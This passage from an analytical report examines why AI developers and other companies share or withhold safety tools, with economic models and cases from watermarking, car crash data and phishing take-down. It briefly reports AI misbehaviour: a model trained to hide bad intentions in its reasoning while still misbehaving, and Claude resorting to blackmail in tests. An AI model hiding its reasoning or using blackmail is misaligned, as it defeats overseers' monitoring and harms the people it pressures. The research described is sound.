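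OpenAI's image checker is better evidence about motives. Anyone can use it, and newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply to check larger numbers of images. Developers train models on images as well as text, so a company that wanted to stop rivals from cleaning their training data would have reason to restrict both detectors. OpenAI restricts its text detector much more tightly. Its explanation, that text detection is less reliable, accounts for the difference well. The limits on bulk image checks leave some doubt, because they would also keep a rival from running the millions of checks needed to clean a training set.

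### Unpublished research

Methods and test results can help a rival as much as software can. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

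An embargo on strategic papers probably affects capabilities research more than safety research. The reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons is more worrying for safety, because a finding about how Gemini fails a test could help every developer whose model has the same fault. One former employee also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks security papers and said it publishes them after giving the affected developer time to fix the problem. In the same month, DeepMind published a long paper on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI, so the rules did not stop it from publishing all safety work.

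Former OpenAI employees have raised similar concerns about what the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer there for about a year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it should do more to share it. The work French-Owen described addressed practical problems such as abuse and self-harm, and the essay did not blame competition. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, left in October 2024 partly because the limits on publishing had become too tight. Brundage had helped write OpenAI's publication rules and still thought it reasonable for a company to have some.

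OpenAI has also published findings that rivals could use immediately, including a warning about one way of training models. In March 2025, its researchers showed that when they penalised a model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning, the model learned to hide those intentions and often kept misbehaving.

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a developer withholding evidence because it could help rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that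 it could accelerate other developers.

Anthropic may have wanted to avoid helping its competitors because it fears a race towards dangerous AI, because it wants to stay ahead of them, or quite possibly for both reasons. Whatever the motive, the redactions prevent readers outside the company from checking most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. However, METR was able to disclose that it had seen more than it could publish, which outsiders can't usually learn about withheld research.

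### Safety tools that anyone can use

Developers have also given away a good deal of safety software. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model trained to label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, with categories such as violence or criminal plans. A business can run it alongside its own chatbot and block whatever it flags. Meta has since released several newer versions, including Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, which can also judge images. The licence is free for almost everyone, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for permission, which allows Meta to refuse its largest rivals.

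OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, has no such limit. Most classifiers learn one fixed set of rules in training, but this model reads a policy that the user writes in ordinary language and reasons about whether a piece of content breaks it. A games forum could ban discussion of cheating and change the rule the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI based the model on an internal tool and published the weights of two sizes under a licence that allows commercial use. It acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better on complex risks. OpenAI did not release its own labelled examples, which are expensive to collect.

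In the same month, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how AI models behave. A researcher describes a situation in a sentence or two, such as a model discovering fraud at the company where it works. One AI model plays the users and the tools in that situation over many turns, while the model under test responds. A third model reads the transcripts and scores them for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models, including its competitors', using 111 of these descriptions, which it published with the code. In January 2026 it released a second version with more scenarios and with measures to make them harder for a model to recognise as tests.

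ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that maintains free safety software for online platforms. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with about $27 million for its first four years, and its backers include Google, OpenAI, the chat service Discord and the games company Roblox. One of its tools, Osprey, began as Discord's in-house system for investigating abuse. It lets platforms write rules that act on suspicious behaviour as it happens. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. Small platforms gain most from such software because they face many of the same abusers as large ones but can't afford large safety teams.

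### Do developers release only what costs them little?

The table lists what developers released and what they withheld. OpenAI researcher Su Weijie has said that the textGrain algorithm will be released later as open source, 樊 reports.

| Tool | Released | Kept by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (Google) | Method and code | Keys that recognise Gemini's text |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | Technical paper, with code promised | Keys, and the detector except for approved researchers |
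| Keyrings and TextOrca (Mistral) | Method | Keys that recognise Mistral's text |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Model weights, with a limit for the largest companies | Training examples |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Model weights | In-house version and labelled examples |
| Petri (Anthropic) | Code and test scenarios | Anthropic's other internal tests |

Most of these releases probably did little to reduce their owners' competitive advantage. Large competitors already had classifiers for harmful content, and few people choose a chatbot for the quality of its watermark. The owner often benefits too. Outside researchers who use Petri may discover faults in Claude that Anthropic would otherwise have had to find itself. Anthropic's own first comparison also put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at or near the top for safety, which was good publicity. The parts that owners kept, such as labelled examples and keys,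 tend to be the hardest for a rival to replace.

Keeping watermark keys secret is weak evidence of hoarding. Publishing a key would soon ruin the watermark, so even a developer with no commercial interest would keep it secret. Withholding labelled examples is slightly stronger evidence, though the examples may contain private messages or material that is illegal to share.

Nobody outside a company knows how much an exclusive tool is worth to it, so inferring from a release that the tool was worth little risks circular reasoning. Secrecy about the basic idea can't explain why OpenAI withheld its text watermark, however. Anthropic traces its own type of watermark to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, who described the idea in public. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published theirs a few months later. Competitors could therefore have built a text watermark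 in 2023 without OpenAI's help, so OpenAI withheld its tool even though it had little exclusivity value.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an important exception, because few safety methods have been worth more commercially and OpenAI published it where competitors could use it. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to make AI systems do what people want. In early 2022 OpenAI described how it had used the technique to make a language model follow instructions, and later that year it used a similar method to build ChatGPT.

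OpenAI did so before anyone knew how large the chatbot market would be. DeepMind's stricter rules came after ChatGPT's success, as did the complaints from former OpenAI staff. This order suggests that developers become less open as a method's commercial value becomes clear. A few cases can't establish that, and some of the releases in the table date from the years of fiercest competition.

### What outsiders can't see

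An unpublished safety method may be unfinished. It may work on one company's models and fail on others, or its developers may have dropped it for something better. Even a finished tool takes work to release, since someone has to remove confidential code, write instructions and answer users' questions. The engineers who could do this are usually the ones the company wants on its next model. A developer can also release a tool too early. OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in 2023, when universities were already using AI detectors on millions of essays, and had to withdraw it after six months.

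Other work is dangerous to publish. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards helps developers fix those safeguards, but attackers can also use it, at least until the fix is in place. A company might reasonably share such a list with its competitors but not with the public. Outsiders would then count the list as withheld, even though the people best placed to use it had received it.

The public record is also skewed toward releases. Companies announce what they release, but withheld tools become public only when someone leaks a document, a former employee writes about them, or an evaluator reports a redaction. Outsiders can't tell what share of safety tools developers withhold because they don't know how many exist. Former employees saw only their own part of the company, and those who left unhappy may be more inclined to talk.

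OpenAI's statement of August 2024 discusses evasion, false positives and non-native speakers at some length but leaves out the survey of ChatGPT users. Without the leak, a reader of the statement would have had no evidence that customers' reactions played any part in the decision.

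## Which incentives favour withholding?

OpenAI had several possible reasons for keeping its text detector to itself, from the risk of losing users to the danger of helping evaders, and each calls for a different remedy. A simple condition helps to tell such reasons apart. The owner of a safety tool gains by sharing it if

S + R > V + C

S is the safety benefit to the owner when others cause less harm because they use its tool. R is what others give in return, such as money or the use of their own tools. V is the exclusivity value, the business advantage the owner loses once rivals can use the tool too. C covers the other drawbacks of sharing, including engineering work, legal exposure and help to people trying to evade the tool. The condition is an illustration and does not come from the research literature.

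### A worked example

Suppose that V = 30, C = 5, S = 10 and R = 0 for a developer's new detector. The numbers are invented and could stand for millions of dollars. Sharing the detector would bring the developer 10 and cost it 35, so the developer withholds it. Everyone else would have gained a total of 60 from sharing, including any business that rivals would have won from the developer, so the net gain to all would have been 60 + 10 − 30 − 5 = 35.

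Making the tool easier to share would not change the developer's decision here. If better software and a standard contract cut C to 1, the developer would still gain 10 and lose 31 by sharing. But if C stays at 5 and others offer a return of 28, the developer would gain 38 and lose 35, so sharing becomes worthwhile. If the return is a cash payment, the developer ends up 3 better off and the others keep 32 of their 60. Any payment between 25 and 60 would benefit both sides.

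Such a bargain can still fail. Suppose six companies would each gain 10 from the detector. They could raise 28 by paying a little under 5 each. But if the owner can't keep the detector from companies that don't pay, each company has a reason to hold back and let the other five pay.

Many of the people who would benefit are in no position to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure: AI systems often harm third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce the harm. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images without consent, for instance, the victim suffers much of the harm. Preventing that harm adds to the 60 in the example but adds almost nothing to S.

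### The incentives one by one

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, lists possible motives for what it calls "safety hoarding", drawing on news reports and conversations with current and former staff of AI companies. It expresses confidence that leading developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. It suggests that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most of the withholding. The motives it lists are therefore largely speculative, although some have support elsewhere.

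**Loss of a lead** raises V. The essay argues that business customers pay for safety and reliability, so a developer may not want to give away the methods behind them. A technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model more useful. Both points are plausible, but the essay has no documented case of a developer withholding a technique for this reason. A reader commented that customers will pay to avoid everyday failures, but not for a slightly lower risk of global catastrophe, because that risk falls on them whichever supplier they choose. If so, V is lowest for tools against the gravest dangers, and commercial advantage is a poor explanation for withholding those.

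**Free riding** lowers R, as in the example of the six companies. A developer can also miss out on a return from its own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, because it doesn't receive full payment for the value its safety work creates. The competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

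**Losing users to a rival without the safeguard** fits the condition less neatly, because the loss comes from using a safeguard, not from sharing it. But a watermark bothers users mainly when outsiders can detect it, so the lost users belong under C. OpenAI's 2023 survey of ChatGPT users suggested such a loss. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) argues more generally that if users can move to a competitor without a watermark, the provider bears the costs while society gets much of the benefit. According to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), companies respond by doing the minimum the rules require. A promise by rivals to adopt the same safeguard would remove most of the loss and would count as a return, R.

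**Embarrassing findings** also raise C. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that AI providers have little motivation to produce evidence that somebody used their tools to make misleading content. The essay's conversations provide some direct evidence about research. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, described pushback on several projects that drew attention to the risk of human extinction. Leo Gao, who worked there at the time, said OpenAI published most of its research on that risk, but warned that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. The three accounts don't agree, and they cover only one company.

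The essay also suggests that a developer might hide a safety technique that is too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the developer doesn't use it. This is pure speculation, but the fear of bad publicity is realistic. Another reader recalled that after Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, many news articles vilified Claude. The reader considered this a punishment for openness.

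**Legal exposure** is a third part of C. A developer that shares a record of its model's dangerous answers creates evidence that it knew about them, which a claimant's lawyer might later use. But keeping quiet can create greater exposure. General Motors knew for years that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags, and it eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths and forfeited $900 million to the US government. A legal department that considers long-term liability may therefore favour disclosure to regulators, if not to competitors.

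**Being first to meet future rules** would add to V. A developer that expects stricter laws could keep a technique to itself and win customers while its rivals struggle to comply. The essay offers this as a theory, and the history of watermarks gives it little support. Google published its SynthID-Text method almost two years before the EU's marking rules took effect, which a company bent on a regulatory lead would not have done.

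Anthropic staff gave the essay's writer a different account of how the company makes such decisions. One said in 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even where that hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. Another said more recently that teams weigh how useful the work would be to others against the effort of publishing it (C). That test is more generous than S + R > V + C, which leaves out other people's gains. A company whose staff care about those gains will share some tools that a purely commercial owner would keep.

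### Companies can fail to share even when they don't compete

Two economic models from the early 2000s examine why companies do or don't share information about computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, started with two companies that each protect one set of confidential data. Company i spends xᵢ on security and would lose Lᵢ in a breach. Each company shares a portion θ of its security information, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The probability of a breach at company i, written Pᵢ, falls when the company spends more and when it receives more from its partner, company j. Each company chooses its spending so as to make its expected total cost as small as possible:

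Pᵢ(xᵢ, θⱼxⱼ) · Lᵢ + xᵢ

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a company as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose companies A and B would each spend $9 million without sharing, but now each shares half of what it knows. Each can then cut its spending to $6 million, because half of its partner's $6 million makes up the difference. Both are as secure as before, and each saves $3 million. The table shows what happens if one stops sharing.

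| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $9 million | $9 million |
| Both share half | $6 million | $6 million |
| Only B shares half | $4.5 million | $9 million |

A saves another $1.5 million by keeping its information to itself, because without A's help B has to go back to spending $9 million, and A receives half of that larger effort. Sharing lets a partner spend less, which leaves the partner with less to offer in return. B has the same incentive to withhold as long as A shares. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without added incentives, the only stable outcome is for neither to share. In the table, B spends $9 million whether or not it keeps sharing after A has stopped, so the conclusion depends on sharing having at least a small cost, as it does in practice.

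Gordon and colleagues deliberately left competition out of their model. The model assumes that a company neither gains nor loses when its partner suffers a breach, so S and V are both zero. C is also zero, which leaves only R, and free riding eliminates that. They note that if a company's profits rose when a rival suffered a breach, this alone would discourage sharing. A tool that gives its owner a lead creates that kind of incentive, so the model probably understates how strongly the owner will want to withhold it.

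The model also shows that sharing doesn't always make companies safer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a company that receives shared information cuts its own spending so much that its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, although its total costs fall. Similarly, an AI developer that received a free detector might stop work on its own detector and save money without becoming any safer.

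As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues proposed that the organisation running the sharing scheme charge each company for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. Each company would then treat its partner's losses as its own. But the organisation would have to verify those losses and know how spending affects risk at each company, which would be difficult. At the time, companies had few incentives to share. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody about security incidents, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

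### Can competition encourage sharing?

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) added competition for customers and reached a more hopeful result. In its model, two companies that sell similar products each decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices.

Sharing security information hurts the company that does it, because the information may leak and frighten its customers. Gal-Or and Ghose give the example of the software company NGSS, which broke off relations with CERT, a centre that collects reports of security flaws, in January 2003. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed NGSS's reports to third parties, including potential competitors. Sharing also helps the competitor that receives the information, because customers trust a company more when it can learn from another's experience.

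A company that shares a safety tool can benefit if the tool strengthens demand for a competitor's product, because the competitor will then charge more and the company can raise its own price without losing as many customers. This benefit is larger when the two products are close substitutes, because each company's sales then depend more on the other's price. Companies in more competitive markets may therefore share more.

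A few numbers make the mechanism clearer. Say that a company loses b₁ sales for each dollar it adds to its price and gains b₂ sales for each dollar its competitor adds. It follows from the model's pricing equations that sharing raises a company's profit if

b₂ × (sales the competitor gains) > 2b₁ × (sales the sharer loses)

with both changes measured before anyone adjusts their prices. Suppose that sharing brings the competitor 5 extra sales and costs the sharer 1, and that b₁ = 1. If the products are close substitutes, with b₂ = 0.8, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so sharing pays. If they are distant ones, with b₂ = 0.2, the left side is only 1, and it doesn't.

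The same inequality shows why the result doesn't extend to a tool that gives its owner a lead. Customers respond more to a company's own price than to its competitor's, so b₂ is always smaller than b₁. Sharing can therefore be profitable only if the sharer loses less than half as many sales as the competitor gains. If the competitor uses a detector to build a better model and its new customers come from the detector's owner, the loss is about as large as the gain, and sharing is unprofitable however competitive the market is. Gal-Or and Ghose's result holds only if sharing increases demand for the competitor's product, and they warn that joining a sharing scheme may not benefit a company that loses its competitive advantage.

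The same detector can fall on either side of this line, depending on whether rivals use it to filter training data or to run a joint checking service. Gal-Or and Ghose's argument supports sharing the detector for a joint checking service, perhaps on terms that forbid using it to filter training data.

A developer's incentive to share a safety tool also depends on whether the tool's costs rise with use. Gal-Or and Ghose found that companies have less reason to share security information when security costs rise with sales, because sharing lowers a competitor's cost for each additional sale and lets it cut prices. A classifier that screens every chatbot message has costs of this kind. If a developer found a way to run one at a tenth of the cost, sharing the method would help rivals undercut its prices. Sharing a test that is run once before a model's release would not have this effect.

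Gal-Or and Ghose calculate that companies acting on their own will share less than is best for society, even when sharing is profitable. Companies would share more if they set their security policies together, but still not enough. Gal-Or and Ghose warn that companies might also use this coordination to agree on prices. Neither model has been tested on AI developers, and both papers call for better evidence on how companies behave.

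### Why autonomous-vehicle companies keep their crash data

Some of the best evidence on motives comes from the makers of self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations who worked with data on crashes and near-crashes. Six worked for established car manufacturers or suppliers, and most of the others for companies that specialise in autonomous driving. The interviews, held in 2023, lasted 50 to 90 minutes, and two of the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

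All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One complained that test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". Earlier research had blamed privacy law and the difficulty of handling huge files, but the interviewees considered these problems manageable. Most of their companies already blurred faces, for example. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be just an excuse.

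The main obstacle to sharing crash data was what a competitor could learn from it. Crash records show what a company regards as dangerous, and companies have worked hard to decide this. One interviewee's team searched for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision, and anyone who obtained the records could copy that idea. The data could also reveal how a company's sensors and software work, including those of unreleased prototypes, and where its cars tend to fail. Interviewees also worried about legal liability, since many of the recorded incidents involved drivers who were breaking the law.

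Most of these worries belong under V, and liability belongs under C. The interviews also suggest why R seemed low. One interviewee said that every company hoped to have "the only dataset that has all the secret information", which can't be true of all of them. If each company overrates its own data and underrates everyone else's, a fair exchange will look like a bad deal to all of them. Letting companies examine a sample of one another's data before they commit might correct this.

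Preparing the data was also expensive, and one company had a team of 600 to 700 people labelling it. Such data resembles the labelled examples that OpenAI withheld when it released gpt-oss-safeguard. Both are expensive to produce and reveal what their owner considers harmful. A detection key is different because it doesn't reveal how the owner's models work or fail.

Some interviewees were open to limited cooperation. One company was working on a method that lets several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. Several interviewees said they would rather share with universities than with competitors, because this would help their company's reputation and carry less commercial risk.

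The study interviewed only twelve people, too few to represent an industry, and the researchers found them through personal contacts, which may have favoured people unusually willing to talk. The interviews reflect a Western viewpoint, and the researchers did not observe the interviewees at work. People who work with data all day may overestimate its importance to their employer's success.

The comparison with AI is imperfect too. *On closed-door AI safety research* treats the study as an example of safety hoarding, but also gives reasons why hoarding may have appeared earlier among car companies. Car buyers already demand safety, and a company must show that a self-driving car is safe before putting it on the road, so safety is a large part of what these companies compete on. Safety matters less to people choosing a chatbot, so V is probably lower for most AI safety tools than for crash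 data.

### The case for sharing with competitors

A serious accident at one AI company could damage all of them, because customers might lose trust in the technology and governments might restrict it. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) calls this a "shared downside" and gives the nuclear power industry as an example. After the accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies set up and paid for a private regulator, INPO, which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. A shared downside increases S in the condition, because the owner of a safety tool benefits when its competitors have fewer accidents.

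Suppose an accident anywhere in the industry would cost the owner 1,000, and sharing its tool would reduce the probability of one by one percentage point. S is then 10, as in the earlier example. With V = 30, C = 5 and no return, the owner would gain from sharing only if it reduced the probability by more than 3.5 points. A shared downside is therefore a strong reason to share a tool that prevents likely or very costly accidents, but a weak one if the tool makes only small improvements.

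The incentive to withhold also depends on whether customers blame one developer or all of them. If a chatbot tries to blackmail a business customer, the customer can't easily find out whether another company's chatbot is safer, because such incidents are rare. The customer may give up on chatbots altogether, which hurts every developer. But customers can easily see how often a chatbot refuses reasonable requests, and they can switch to one that refuses less. A developer with a better way of separating harmless requests from dangerous ones therefore has a competitive reason not to share it, even though it is a safety tool. The argument for sharing is strongest for rare and severe failures, but customers are also least willing to pay a single supplier to prevent those.

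Companies have sometimes given away valuable safety inventions. Sandhaus and colleagues recall that Volvo let other manufacturers use its design for the modern seat belt, which has reportedly saved millions of lives. OpenAI's 2019 article lists conditions that make cooperation easier, such as trust that others will reciprocate and little to gain from not cooperating. For instance, no company can win customers by ignoring a standard that every company must meet to enter the market.

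However, a shared danger doesn't guarantee cooperation. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies race even though a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whoever causes it. As more companies enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. They may continue even when they expect the race to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, and only participants can win.

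The level of danger may also affect how companies behave. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies face a shared risk of disaster and race forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Companies that disagree about the danger would therefore disagree about whether to slow down.

These models concern how fast companies develop AI and don't include the sharing of tools. Still, one result suggests that a company could benefit from giving away a safety tool even without a contract. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a company credibly commits to greater safety, its competitors slow down too. If giving away a safety tool worked as such a commitment, the owner would gain from a safer race. But the gift could also speed competitors up. The LessWrong essay suggests that a developer that has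 to do its own safety research has fewer people left to make its models more capable, so competitors that received the tool for free might use the freed staff to go faster. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) favours joint safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, while acknowledging that AI companies want to beat their competitors. Joint research has an advantage over sharing finished tools because when several developers fund and build a tool together, none of them has a lead to lose, so V is close to zero from the start.

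### Secrecy on security grounds

*PURA* (2026), which proposes a text watermark, warns that publishing a robust design may lead others to develop stronger ways of removing or forging the mark. A developer may therefore keep a tool secret purely for the public's benefit. This reason for secrecy also falls under C, help to evaders.

The LessWrong essay gives other reasons why withholding may be right. Research into how a model works could help others build more powerful models. A preliminary finding could cause a false alarm, and people might then ignore a real one. Text about AI systems that misbehave could teach future models to misbehave if it ended up in their training data. According to the essay, this last risk probably doesn't always outweigh the benefits of publishing.

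Security is a better reason for keeping a key secret than for keeping a method secret. A company can replace a leaked key, whereas a secret method loses its protection for good once someone works it out. Outside experts may also find flaws in a published method, such as Mistral's, before attackers do.

A company can cite security as its reason for withholding a tool whatever its real motive. Outsiders can test that reason by asking whether the company would also refuse to give vetted researchers access that does not help anyone evade the tool. With a text detector, for example, the company could run the program itself, accept text only from approved researchers, limit the number of checks and return only a verdict. If it refuses even this, fear of evasion is unlikely to be its main reason.

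Anthropic does fairly well on this test because several kinds of organisation can apply to use its detector. OpenAI did badly with its text detector until October 2026, even though it had already run an access programme for its image classifier. But ChatGPT's text carried no watermark at the time, so researchers could have tried the detector only on samples that OpenAI made for them. The test reveals more about Google, because it watermarks Gemini's text and lets journalists try its detector for other media, but has not publicly offered a similar arrangement for text. The risk of evasion doesn't fully explain why Google treats text differently.

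A company may refuse access because it doesn't trust the tool's accuracy or lacks the staff to vet applicants and answer their questions, so a refusal doesn't prove that it is hoarding. If it refuses everybody, the tool may simply be unfinished. If it admits university researchers but turns away competitors who would accept the same restrictions, exclusivity value is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's programme for text excludes all commercial use, which would keep out both a rival that wanted to clean its training data and a company that wanted to sell plagiarism checks. Excluding the second company fits OpenAI's stated worry about errors.

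## What did withholding cost among cybersecurity companies?

The interviews with car companies help explain why rivals keep safety data to themselves, but they don't measure the harm this does. *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) measured it for phishing, a fraud in which criminals copy a bank's website and email people links to the copy, hoping they will type in their passwords. Moore and Clayton obtained lists of phishing sites that competing security companies did not share with one another, and measured how much longer a site survived when the company responsible for removing it didn't know about it.

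### Why take-down companies kept their lists private

A bank can't delete a phishing site itself, because the site runs on someone else's computer, usually on free web space or a server that the criminals have broken into. The bank has to ask the host to remove the page, or ask the company that registered the web address to suspend it. Many banks pay a specialist take-down company to do this.

To find phishing sites, a take-down company uses reports from its client banks, its own detectors, and feeds of suspicious addresses from volunteers and other organisations. *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"?* (Clayton and Moore, 2008) reports that take-down companies sold their own feeds but did not share them. The companies competed on price, service and speed, and a more complete list of phishing sites gave banks another reason to choose a company.

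Suppose company B discovers a site that imitates a bank under contract with company A. Nobody pays B to remove the site, so B leaves it alone. A would remove it but doesn't know it exists. If B told A, B would give up part of its selling point (V), get nothing back (R = 0), and gain nothing from A's client being safer (S = 0).

### How Moore and Clayton compared the feeds

Moore and Clayton collected six months of data. Two take-down companies, which they call A and B, supplied their feeds under non-disclosure agreements. The researchers added reports from a company whose brand phishers often imitated and from PhishTank, a public website where volunteers report suspected phishing sites and vote on one another's reports.

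In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) used a program that visited each reported site repeatedly until the site stopped responding or changed. They measured a site's lifetime from when they first knew it existed to the last time the program saw the fake page. They sorted all the sites that imitated A's clients by whether A had found them first, found them late or missed them, and did the same for B. They ignored sites that imitated other companies' clients, because A and B had little reason to list those.

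On average, phishing sites stayed online about five days longer if the responsible company never learned about them, and about two days longer if it learned about them late. These figures come from *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, a talk that Moore and Clayton gave in April 2008, shows how much the two companies differed in an earlier analysis that covers only October to December 2007.

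| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites imitating its clients | 7,106 | 2,178 |
| Missed by the company | 2,219 (31%) | 115 (5%) |
| Found by others first | 2,225 (31%) | 80 (4%) |
| Average lifetime if only the company knew | 13 hours | 16 hours |
| Average lifetime if others knew first | 51 hours | 31 hours |
| Average lifetime if the company never knew | 112 hours | 43 hours |

B may not have been much better at detection. Many of its clients were small banks and credit unions, while A worked for several large national banks, and both companies missed a larger share of sites when criminals attacked a bank more often. Over the full six months, A missed about half of the roughly 2,400 sites that imitated one of its clients. The missed sites lasted 254 hours on average, compared with 21 hours for sites that only A knew about.

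This comparison may make A look better than it was. Some sites may appear only in A's feed because A removed them before anybody else noticed, which would make them look easier to remove than the rest. The sites that A found late are a fairer test. They lasted 51 hours on average, and A didn't know about them for the first 41, so they typically disappeared about 10 hours after A learned of them.

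A second set of data shows the same pattern. In January 2008, pages on free web space that imitated a large online business lasted 4.3 hours if the business knew about them and 115 hours if it didn't.

But sharing lists would not have solved the whole problem, because a company can know about a site and do nothing. One criminal gang put copies of about 20 banks' websites behind each of its web addresses, so anyone who got an address suspended protected all of them. A and B tracked the gang's addresses all the time, but they worked to remove them only when the gang was attacking their own clients. Addresses that appeared on those days lasted 41 to 48 hours on average, compared with 141 hours for addresses that appeared when neither company had a client under attack.

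### How the $326 million estimate works

The blog post estimates that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. To convert the extra hours into a dollar amount, Moore and Clayton needed to know how many people a phishing site deceives each day and how much each victim loses.

Some of the servers that criminals had broken into were publishing their visitor statistics, probably without their owners realising. As Moore explained in *Phishing and the economics of e-crime* (2007), the statistics for about 30 sites showed how many people had reached the "thank you" page that appears after a visitor submits personal details. Files of stolen details from other sites suggested that about half of the entries were fake, with names such as "Die Spammer". The researchers settled on 8.5 real victims a day, plus another 8.5 before anyone detects the site. For the loss per victim they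 used $572, which the research firm Gartner had estimated as the average cost of identity theft. The amount at risk because companies didn't share is then

extra hours per site × (8.5 / 24) × number of sites × $572

In late 2007, the 2,219 phishing sites that A missed each lasted about 98 hours longer than Moore and Clayton would have expected if A had known about them, which put an extra $44 million at risk. The 2,225 sites that A found late lasted about 41 hours longer, which added $18 million. The total of $62 million was more than half of the $117 million that these sites put at risk among A's clients during those three months. For B's clients, the cost of not sharing was less than $1 million.

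Clayton and Moore put the cost over the full six months at $163 million for A's clients and $3.5 million for B's. Their annual estimate of $326 million is exactly twice the figure for A's clients, so it comes almost entirely from them.

The formula does not quite reproduce these numbers. It converts the 17,000 extra hours for B's clients to $3.4 million, close to the researchers' figure, but the 587,000 extra hours for A's clients to only $119 million. The slides don't explain the difference. With $119 million for A, the annual total for both companies would be about $245 million. Multiplying the figures for late 2007 by four gives about $250 million.

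The assumptions behind the formula are a larger source of error. Moore and Clayton warned in their talk that their estimate of the total cost of phishing was "the product of several fuzzy estimates". In September 2007 Moore put the annual loss from ordinary phishing sites at $160 million. By April 2008 the estimate had risen to $460 million, because other feeds had shown that PhishTank contained only about 35% of the sites. The number of victims per day is based on data from about 30 sites, and Gartner's $572 covers identity theft in general. A bank may also stop a thief's transfer, so money at risk is not always stolen. The formula may also understate the loss, because it covers the clients of only two companies and leaves out the gang that attacked 20 banks at once.

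An old phishing site would do little harm if criminals had stopped sending people there. To check whether they had, Moore, Clayton and Henry Stern compared the lifetimes of phishing sites with spam records from the email security company Cisco IronPort (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2009). They found that spam campaigns for some long-lived sites had continued. Threatpost quotes the researchers as saying this made them more confident in their rough estimate, which they now put at $330 million. The evidence for the extra days online is still much stronger than the evidence for any dollar figure.

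### Do other security companies see different threats?

Take-down companies could be unusually secretive, or unusually likely to miss what the others find. To test whether the pattern is more general, researchers have measured overlap, the share of one feed's entries that also appear in another. An entry is usually an "indicator", such as the internet address of a computer that attackers use or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

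*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the paid feeds of two leading vendors with each other and with four large open feeds. The two paid services supplied 420,173 indicators, according to LARG*net's *The added value of threat intelligence*, and almost none appeared in more than one feed. To check whether the vendors were simply following different attackers, the researchers also compared their indicators for 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. The overlap averaged only 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it a month after the first, on average.

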